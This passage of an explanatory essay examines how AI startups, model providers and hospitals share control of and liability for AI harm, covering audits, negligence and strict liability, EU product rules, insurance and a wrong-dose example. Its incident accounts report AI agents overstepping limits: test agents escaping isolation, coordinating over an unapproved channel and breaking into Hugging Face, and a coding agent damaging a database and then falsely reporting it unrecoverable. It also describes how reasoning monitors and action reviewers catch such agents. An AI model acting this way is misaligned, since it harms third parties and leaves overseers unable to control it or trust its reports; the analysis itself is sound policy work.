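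The provider of the underlying model could not have removed the access Replit had granted, but Lemkin could have kept an independent backup. He initially believed the agent when it wrongly told him he could not restore the data, but he eventually recovered it himself. The Stack points out that Replit's instructions described how to reverse database changes. A customer should know how to restore its records without asking the AI that damaged them, but the main failure was Replit's.

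#### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including one used only internally. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting service. The evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research examined part of the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated through a channel OpenAI had not approved and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

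OpenAI already had two controls that might have stopped the agents from entering Hugging Face's systems, but it applied neither to these tests. It checks its commercial products with extra software that reviews risky actions, and it monitors many of its internal systems by scanning the reasoning that models write out as they work. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for.

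People also missed an earlier chance to act. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the unapproved channel or its significance. Setting a clear rule about whom to tell would have taken little effort.

Hugging Face had weaknesses of its own, including flaws in how it processed uploaded data, and has since fixed them, but its monitoring worked. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, three days before an alert at OpenAI started the investigation that uncovered the agents' activity. The smaller company therefore detected and announced the attack before OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, understood what had happened. OpenAI is still mainly responsible for prevention, since it ran the tests and could have stopped them.

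#### The AI tool inside Binance

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) traces the attack to June, when an engineer downloaded a developer tool that attackers had tampered with. Binance detected the infection and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked with him. In September, they invited a second engineer to interviews for a fake job and gave him a coding test containing malware.

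On 20 October the attackers used a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to start emptying the exchange's wallets. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) reports that the first transfers, from five wallets, took four minutes. A person who had to notice the theft and then phone a colleague would probably have been too late to stop them.

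Binance was best placed to prevent this at several points. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told the Jerusalem Post that only the AI tool was new and that the attackers otherwise used familiar methods, including exploiting a deployment permission that was too broad. If Binance's tool ran on a rented model, the provider might have noticed odd requests, but only Binance could decide which computers the tool could reach. Stronger limits on the tool might not have been enough, since the attackers had other ways to move through the network. Requiring a second approval for large transfers, on a separate system, would have protected the money even after the tool had failed.

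Segal also recommends running unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes after use. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he described this as free and said it would have removed the whole attack. That claim seems too strong, because the June infection came from a tool an engineer had downloaded for work, but a virtual machine would probably have contained the fake coding test. He also advises companies to promise in advance not to punish employees who report such a mistake. An engineer who was secretly looking for another job has a reason to keep quiet.

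### Whether larger firms control AI better

Large firms can do more after a failure. OpenAI moved staff to security work and paused training for two weeks on models meant for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. The notes company could switch off its only product for two weeks, but it might lose its customers. A large provider also has far more data. If a fault affects one request in 100,000, a provider with 10 million similar requests a day would get about 100 examples a day, while the notes company would wait about 50 days for its first.

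The same scale increases the harm. Suppose the notes company produces 2,000 summaries a day and makes a serious error in one of every 1,000, which is two errors a day. A provider whose own product makes one such error per 100,000 requests, but handles 10 million requests a day, makes 100. Each patient is safer with the provider, but the total harm is 50 times greater. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied depended on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so one faulty update could affect many apparently separate products at once.

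Large developers also test stronger models, often before anyone else knows what those models can do. A control that contains a summariser may not contain a model that can find unknown flaws in software. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached real systems during tests, Anthropic discovered that its own models had done the same. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies.

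These cases do not prove that large firms are worse, because journalists and investigators pay more attention to OpenAI or Binance than to a company with twelve employees, and a small firm without monitoring may never discover its failures. In all three incidents, the company that could have prevented the harm either lacked a basic control or had not applied it everywhere, so more staff would have helped only if they had been assigned to add or extend that control.

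A company's size may matter more as training gets cheaper. OpenAI expects that many other companies' models, including open ones, will soon have hacking abilities comparable to those in the July incident. A startup could then download or train a model that needs OpenAI's level of isolation, even if nobody at the startup knows how to set up that isolation. Such a firm should not give the model tools or network access until a specialist has checked the test environment.

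### Buying control from other firms

Small firms can buy some of the expertise they lack. An outside auditor can test the product, and a hosted monitoring service can watch it overnight. Firms in the same field can also share costs. If 20 medical startups evenly split a $400,000 bill for a library of realistic notes and doctors to grade the summaries, each would pay $20,000. They would need to keep some of the notes secret and replace them regularly, or developers would tune their products to pass the test.

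What an audit can establish depends on the auditor's access. METR took no payment for its work at OpenAI, where three of its researchers spent a total of six days at the company's offices. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, more than twice the notes company's yearly safety budget. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the published report. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. It also acknowledges that, when editing the report, it considered whether harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

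An auditor paid by a startup has at least as much reason to be lenient. Hospitals could reduce that pressure by choosing the auditor themselves and receiving the results directly. They should also check what the audit covered. In the agent survey, 25 of 30 agents had at least one documented compliance standard, but only five had published internal safety results. Most of the standards concern data security, not the accuracy of summaries.

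Hosted monitoring has other weaknesses. The service may need to read patients' notes, which gives another company access to confidential records. If the service uses the same model as the product, it may miss the same errors. Someone at the startup still has to respond to its alerts, unless the contract lets the service switch the product off.

A monitoring service can also fail during an emergency. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It advises other companies to prepare such a model before they need it. The notes company probably can't run a model that large, but it could ask its monitoring service whether it has tested such a model.

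### A checklist for judging each firm

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), it is an open question whether AI developers or their customers should be accountable. A regulator, hospital or journalist can still check whether each firm did the work that only it could do. The best evidence is a dated record from before a failure, since a policy that a firm writes afterwards doesn't show what it did at the time.

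An outsider should not expect a small firm to produce as much paperwork as a large one, or to fix a model it cannot change. But a firm that couldn't afford a control should be able to explain how it limited the product to compensate. The hospital should have records of how much time it gave its doctors to read summaries.

| Question | Evidence from the startup | Evidence from the provider |
|---|---|---|
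| Did it test the version in use? | Results on realistic notes, with a pass mark chosen beforehand | Results and known weaknesses for that version |
| Could the AI do more than its task required? | List of permissions and a record of attempts to exceed them | The same for any agents or tools it runs |
| Did the safeguards run everywhere? | Proof that testing cannot affect live records | Proof that monitoring covers internal tests as well as customers' use |
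| Who could stop it, and how quickly? | Names of the responsible person and deputy, and the time taken in the last drill | The same for withdrawing a model or halting a test |
| What happened after the first warning? | Times of the alert, the response and the decision | The same, including warnings from other teams and from customers |
| Could it undo the damage? | Record of a successful restore and a search for other affected patients | An earlier version that customers could return to |
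| Did it tell the others? | Times when it informed hospitals and the provider | Time when it warned other customers with the same fault |
| Did it check the repair? | New test results, including the case that failed | Test results for the corrected model |
| Did an outsider examine it? | Who chose and paid the auditor, what the audit covered and what it found | The same, plus what the provider withheld or removed |

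## Deciding who pays when the AI causes harm

A company can pass every item on that checklist and still injure a patient. The cost then falls on the startup, the provider, the hospital, an insurer, or, if nobody else pays, the patient. Courts decide who pays after the injury, but the rule firms expect a court to apply also affects how much they spend on safety beforehand.

### The basic rules of liability

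Most injury claims in the United States depend on negligence, which *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) defines as failing to take reasonable measures to prevent or limit a harm. Reasonable measures can go beyond what an industry usually does. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a 1932 case in which an American court faulted a tugboat for lacking a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly had none. A receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. Learned Hand, the judge in that case, later turned this comparison into a formula under which a firm is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent.

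Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary safety standards already carry some legal force, because a court can use them to decide what was reasonable. A firm also cannot excuse itself by pointing out that AI is unpredictable. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that courts ask whether a firm could foresee the kind of harm, and give much less weight to whether it could foresee exactly how the harm happened. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

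Strict liability makes a firm pay for harm it causes even if it was careful. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay for any injuries the animal causes. The law also applies strict liability to activities such as blasting with dynamite and, in many countries, to defective products. Someone injured by a product still has to show that it was defective and caused the injury.

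When two firms are liable for the same injury, joint and several liability lets the injured person collect the whole sum from either. The firm that paid can then claim a share from the other. Suppose a court awards a patient $1 million and finds a startup and its provider equally responsible, but the startup has only $100,000. Under joint and several liability, the provider pays the remaining $900,000. If each firm owed only its own half, the provider would pay $500,000 and the patient would receive only $600,000 in total. Many American states have restricted joint and several liability, so the result can depend on where the patient sues.

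### Why a firm with little money spends too little on safety

A court can't collect money that a firm doesn't have. The legal term for someone too poor to pay what a court orders is "judgment proof", and Shavell examined the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose a startup has $2 million, and its product has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million in harm, perhaps by corrupting records at many hospitals at once. A precaution that costs $300,000 a year would cut the risk to 0.2%.

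value to society = (1% − 0.2%) × $100 million = $800,000

value to the startup = (1% − 0.2%) × $2 million = $16,000

The precaution would bring society a net gain of $500,000. But the startup would spend $300,000 to save $16,000, so it doesn't take it. Under strict liability, a firm would need to have about $37.5 million at stake before the precaution paid for itself.

A fault rule does slightly better because a firm that takes the precaution owes nothing if the accident happens anyway, so it avoids the whole 1% risk of having to pay. For this startup, avoiding that risk is still worth only $20,000, and a firm would need at least $30 million before it chose to take the precaution. The startup also has no reason to buy full insurance voluntarily, because an insurer would have to charge at least $1 million a year and the startup's own expected loss is $20,000.

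The calculation leaves out the value of the startup's future business. If investors value the company at $50 million and a disaster would wipe that out, the precaution prevents $400,000 in expected losses and is worth buying. A startup that is about to run out of cash has much less to lose, so a regulator should worry most about those firms. Founders may also care about patients for their own sake, but a regulator can't rely on that.

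Cheaper training makes the problem worse, because more of the firms that own powerful models will have little to lose.

### Making sure that someone can pay

The table applies the main remedies to the same startup.

| Remedy | Effect in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Make the provider pay what the startup cannot | The precaution saves the provider $784,000 a year, so it has a reason to insist on it | The provider may refuse small customers |
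| Require $100 million of insurance | The precaution cuts a fair premium from $1 million to $200,000 | The insurer has to check the precaution, and may not offer the cover at all |
| Require minimum capital | The startup takes the precaution if it must hold about $37.5 million | Few small firms could raise that much |
| Require the precaution by law | The startup must spend the $300,000 whatever its wealth | The regulator has to know the right precaution and inspect |

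A provider that had to pay the other $98 million would gain by requiring the precaution in its contract, or even by paying for it. But with the precaution in place, it would still expect to pay an average of $196,000 a year, over three times the $60,000 that the notes company pays for its model. It would probably raise its prices or turn such customers away. It might reject harmless startups too, if it had no cheap way to tell them from dangerous ones.

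Whether compulsory insurance leads the startup to take the precaution depends heavily on the amount of cover. With only $10 million of cover, taking the precaution would lower its premium by $80,000, which is far too little to justify taking it. Full cover gives the startup a good reason to act, but the precaution and the premium together cost $500,000 a year. If customers won't pay enough to meet that cost, the product probably does more harm than it is worth. An insurer that can't observe precautions will charge careful and careless firms the same price, so the insured startup will have no financial reason to be careful.

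A capital requirement is cruder because it would keep the notes company out of the market along with firms that could cause a disaster. To set a fairer amount, a regulator would have to estimate the most harm each firm could cause.

With safety rules set in advance, a firm's wealth matters only for enforcement. A startup with $2 million can't pay a larger fine. Even if the fine took everything, the regulator would have to catch about one in seven violators each year before complying became cheaper than breaking the rules. The power to take a product off the market is therefore more useful than a large fine, because it removes the danger even when the firm has no money.

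Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, supports liability but objects to commentators who treat it as a reason not to regulate. The example supports this objection when the firm is small and the possible harm is large. But Marcus goes too far in calling liability "pointless" without the right regulation, because a provider that expected to pay the full $100 million would buy the precaution even if no regulator required it.

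American nuclear law combines several of these remedies. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for an accident at the most insurance it can obtain. They propose a similar cap for AI developers who get their safety practices certified. A cap would encourage developers to document their work, but it would weaken their incentive to take precautions, just as a lack of assets does. A firm whose liability stopped at $20 million would save only $160,000 by taking the precaution in the example, so it would skip it. To prevent this, certification would have to require the precaution.

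### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but an update that substantially changes older software can bring it under the new directive.

A patient can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. The patient has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. A court can order a firm to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if the firm refuses. The court will also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, so a startup that neglects its duties under the AI Act may find a later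 claim harder to defend. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only need to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

The maker of a defective component is liable together with the maker of the finished product. The notes company makes the product, and the model it rents is probably a component, although no court has yet applied the directive to a model behind an API. The provider is not liable if the defect came from the notes company's design or instructions. If both are liable, the patient can collect full compensation from either. Neither can reduce what it owes the patient by contract, so the caps in the provider's terms affect only the later dispute between the two firms.

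A firm also becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies someone else's product and puts it back on the market. Unless other safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance or purpose in a way the maker's risk assessment did not foresee and creates or increases a danger. This is a much better test of risk than the AI Act's one-third rule, because fine-tuning that costs a dollar can meet it. A startup that sells a fine-tuned model inside its own product is liable as that product's manufacturer anyway. Its fine-tuning matters mostly when it tries to share liability with the original developer, who can argue that the model was released without the defect.

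The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside any commercial activity. A startup that built its product on such a model would be solely liable for the model's defects. Moonshot AI sells access to the models it publishes, so it might not qualify for the exemption.

Small software firms get some protection in claims between defendants. A manufacturer that has compensated an injured person can normally recover money from the maker of a defective software component. It can't if it agreed by contract to waive that claim and the component's maker was a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market. In EU law, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets. The injured person can still sue the small firm.

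This protection would help the notes company if it supplied its summariser to a large maker of hospital record systems and persuaded that customer to sign the waiver. It would not help the company against its own model provider, because there the small company makes the product and the large provider supplies the component.

The directive compensates people but does not cover businesses' own losses, so Hugging Face could not have used it after OpenAI's agents broke in. OpenAI also had not put the internal model involved on the market. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gap with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, and describes renewed calls for liability rules that would also cover harm during testing.

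### A startup and Google in the same lawsuit

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known American case against both a startup and a large company that supplied it. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 after an intense relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to AI characters. Garcia sued the startup, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida.

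Google did not run the chatbot, but Garcia alleged that the founders had developed the underlying technology at Google, that Google had supplied the startup with computing services, and that Google had known about the dangers. Under this theory, Google had both made a defective component and knowingly assisted the startup's wrongdoing.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue, including both theories against Google. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so the decision meant only that Garcia's claims could succeed if she proved those facts.

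She never had to, because the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also reports the settlements. The defendants did not publish the terms, so outsiders cannot tell how the companies divided the bill, and no court decided whether Google was liable. Providers still have reason to take the ruling seriously, because it exposed Google to the cost and publicity of a possible trial over a startup's product.

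Nine months later the startup filed for bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Computing costs look like a larger cause than lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which repeats figures that 404 Media took from a court declaration, reports that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025. Total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month. The company had already stopped developing its own foundation models and switched to open-weight ones to save money.

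Character.AI asked the bankruptcy court to let it sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports a winning bid of more than $32 million for the platform and another $20 million from Disney, mainly for a licence. Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026) reports that only $24.7 million of the platform bid is cash, and that the court will decide at a hearing on 7 and 8 December whether the sales go ahead.

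The two sales would together raise about $45 million in cash, less than the company's debts. People with unsettled injury claims usually have no collateral, so they are paid after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. A family that sued the startup now might therefore recover only part of an award. Investors had valued this company at $1 billion in 2023, so a high valuation does not ensure that a startup can pay a claim that takes years to reach court. That risk gave Garcia a practical reason to sue Google as well.

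### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

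California relies on its unfair competition law and public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that endangers the community. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the attorney general wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Smalley (2026) adds in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state seeks to restore lost money and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant.

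If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, about what OpenAI planned to spend on computing every four minutes in 2026. A court could find far more violations if it counted each misled customer separately, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more than the penalties would.

OpenAI has said publicly that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and it points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. In a negligence case, the tugboat ruling would weaken the argument that other laboratories have the same problem, but California has not claimed negligence. No court has ruled on the claims. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's legal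 defence may differ from its statements to the press.

The case will do little to settle how a provider and a startup should share a loss, because the harm came from OpenAI's own tests and no startup was involved. It could still influence how much care courts expect from a provider before release. A Florida lawsuit from June 2026 may test strict liability more directly. PPC Land (2026) reports that the suit combines strict liability with negligence, public nuisance and other claims over ChatGPT.

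### Whether providers should pay regardless of fault

Support for strict liability grew in 2026 as AI companies disclosed more incidents with their agents. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that strict liability would shift risk from society to the companies that hope to earn vast revenues.

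Porcaro compares advanced AI with dynamite because both remain dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Under a negligence rule, a judge and jury would have to decide what counts as careful development in a field that changes every few months. Strict liability leaves that decision to the developer, which knows far more about its models. It also gives a company a reason to run fewer dangerous tests. Under negligence, a company that has taken reasonable care can run as many as it likes without paying for the remaining risk.

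Courts would have to stretch the existing doctrine to reach this result. Porcaro acknowledges that the doctrine traditionally covers activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, while most AI break-ins so far have involved data. Dynamite is also a better comparison for a model that can hack computers than for one that summarises a patient's file. A rule about defective products fits ordinary medical software more closely.

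Kahn says strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and could push AI companies into their customers' markets.

There is good reason to doubt that liability would always work. A small developer may not have enough money to pay damages, and in a large enough disaster no company would. Even Anthropic's $146.6 billion would not cover a trillion-dollar catastrophe. Victims would also still have to trace the harm to a particular model, which may be hard after a cyberattack.

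Making developers liable for every defect would discourage them from publishing model weights, because they may earn nothing from the firms that download them. Suppose 10,000 firms download a model, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance every year of causing $10 million in harm through a defect in the model. The developer's expected liability is $1 million a year, and it can't recall the copies. Some developers would stop publishing weights, and startups would lose their main alternative to renting models. A fault rule for open releases would avoid most of this problem. The developer would pay if it skipped reasonable tests or hid a known weakness, but not for every defect found later.

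A provider that had to pay for every failure of its customers' products might prefer to sell those products itself. It could then set the permissions, run the clinical tests and keep the full price, instead of accepting a startup's risks for $60,000 a year. OpenAI already sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, so the notes company could realistically face this kind of competition. Limiting the provider's strict liability to defects in its model would reduce the incentive, because the provider would no longer pay for a startup's programming errors. But the parties would then have to argue about whose part failed, which would remove some of the simplicity that Porcaro wants.

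Strict liability could also fall on the organisations that use AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that this would discourage them from using AI agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. The paper promotes its own system for registering agents as part of the answer, but the concern is reasonable whatever the merits of that system, because a hospital, for example, can't set aside money for a risk that no insurer will price.

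### What insurance covers

Many firms expect their general liability policy to pay if their business injures someone. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that insurers can choose to add to exclude harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and claims against directors.

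Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that cover losses from mistakes by chatbots and other AI tools.

A medical startup can buy both technology errors insurance and general liability insurance and still be uninsured for a patient's injury. The first often excludes bodily injury and the second often excludes professional services, even when neither policy has a clause about AI. The notes company should ask its insurer to confirm in writing that it would pay if an AI-generated summary led to a patient being injured.

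Insurers are cautious partly because many customers depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 startups, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than twenty. If all the startups use one model and fail together, it pays $1 billion about one year in 100 and nothing in the others. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital. If a law made insurance compulsory, insurers might therefore be unwilling to sell it unless the providers or the government agreed to cover the largest losses.

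### A wrong dose in a summary

Suppose a patient takes 5 mg of a blood thinner daily, but a summary from the notes company lists 50 mg. A doctor approves the summary, another prescribes that dose, and the patient bleeds severely. A court values the harm at $2 million. The company can pay only $500,000, and its insurance excludes the claim.

The error could have come from the model or from the company's own code. In the first case, the company sent the correct dose and the provider's model changed it, a few days after the provider updated the model without notice. In the second, the company's code removed the decimal point from "5.0 mg" before sending the note, and the model accurately copied "50 mg".

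| | The model changed the dose | The company's code removed the decimal point |
|---|---|---|
| Fault rule | Each firm pays only if it was careless | The company probably pays, because a simple test would have found the error |
| EU product liability | Both firms are liable | Only the company is liable |
| What the patient can collect from the firms under EU rules | $2 million, at least $1.5 million of it from the provider | $500,000 |
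| What the company can recover from the provider under usual terms | At most about $60,000 | Nothing |

If a flaw in the model caused the harm, the EU rules serve the patient well. The patient can demand the full sum from the provider and leave the two firms to settle how to split it. The provider might recover money through the company's promise to cover claims, but no more than the company has. Under a fault rule, the patient could get nothing from either firm, because the provider might show that it had tested the update properly, and the company might show that its weekly check of saved notes was not due until the next day.

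The company would still have to explain why it had no automatic check on doses. Such a check costs very little, so leaving it out would look careless under Hand's formula. The check has to compare the summary with the original file, because the text that the company sent to the model was already missing the decimal point.

If the company's code was at fault, the patient is $1.5 million short and will probably seek the rest from the hospital. A daily dose of 50 mg may be so unusual for that drug that a careful doctor should have questioned it. Such a mistake by the hospital would not reduce what the company owes the patient under the EU directive, but it could give the patient another defendant with enough money to pay.

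If the notes company had used a free open-weight model that its developer released outside any commercial activity, the patient would be $1.5 million short whichever part had failed. The company might still expect to be better off with such a model, since it would control every update.

All of this depends on a record of what the company sent to the model and what the model returned. Without one, the company could not show that the model had changed the dose, and it might have to pay for a loss that was the provider's responsibility. Before they buy the software, hospitals can protect patients from the remaining shortfall by asking for proof of at least $2 million in insurance for injuries from AI-generated summaries.
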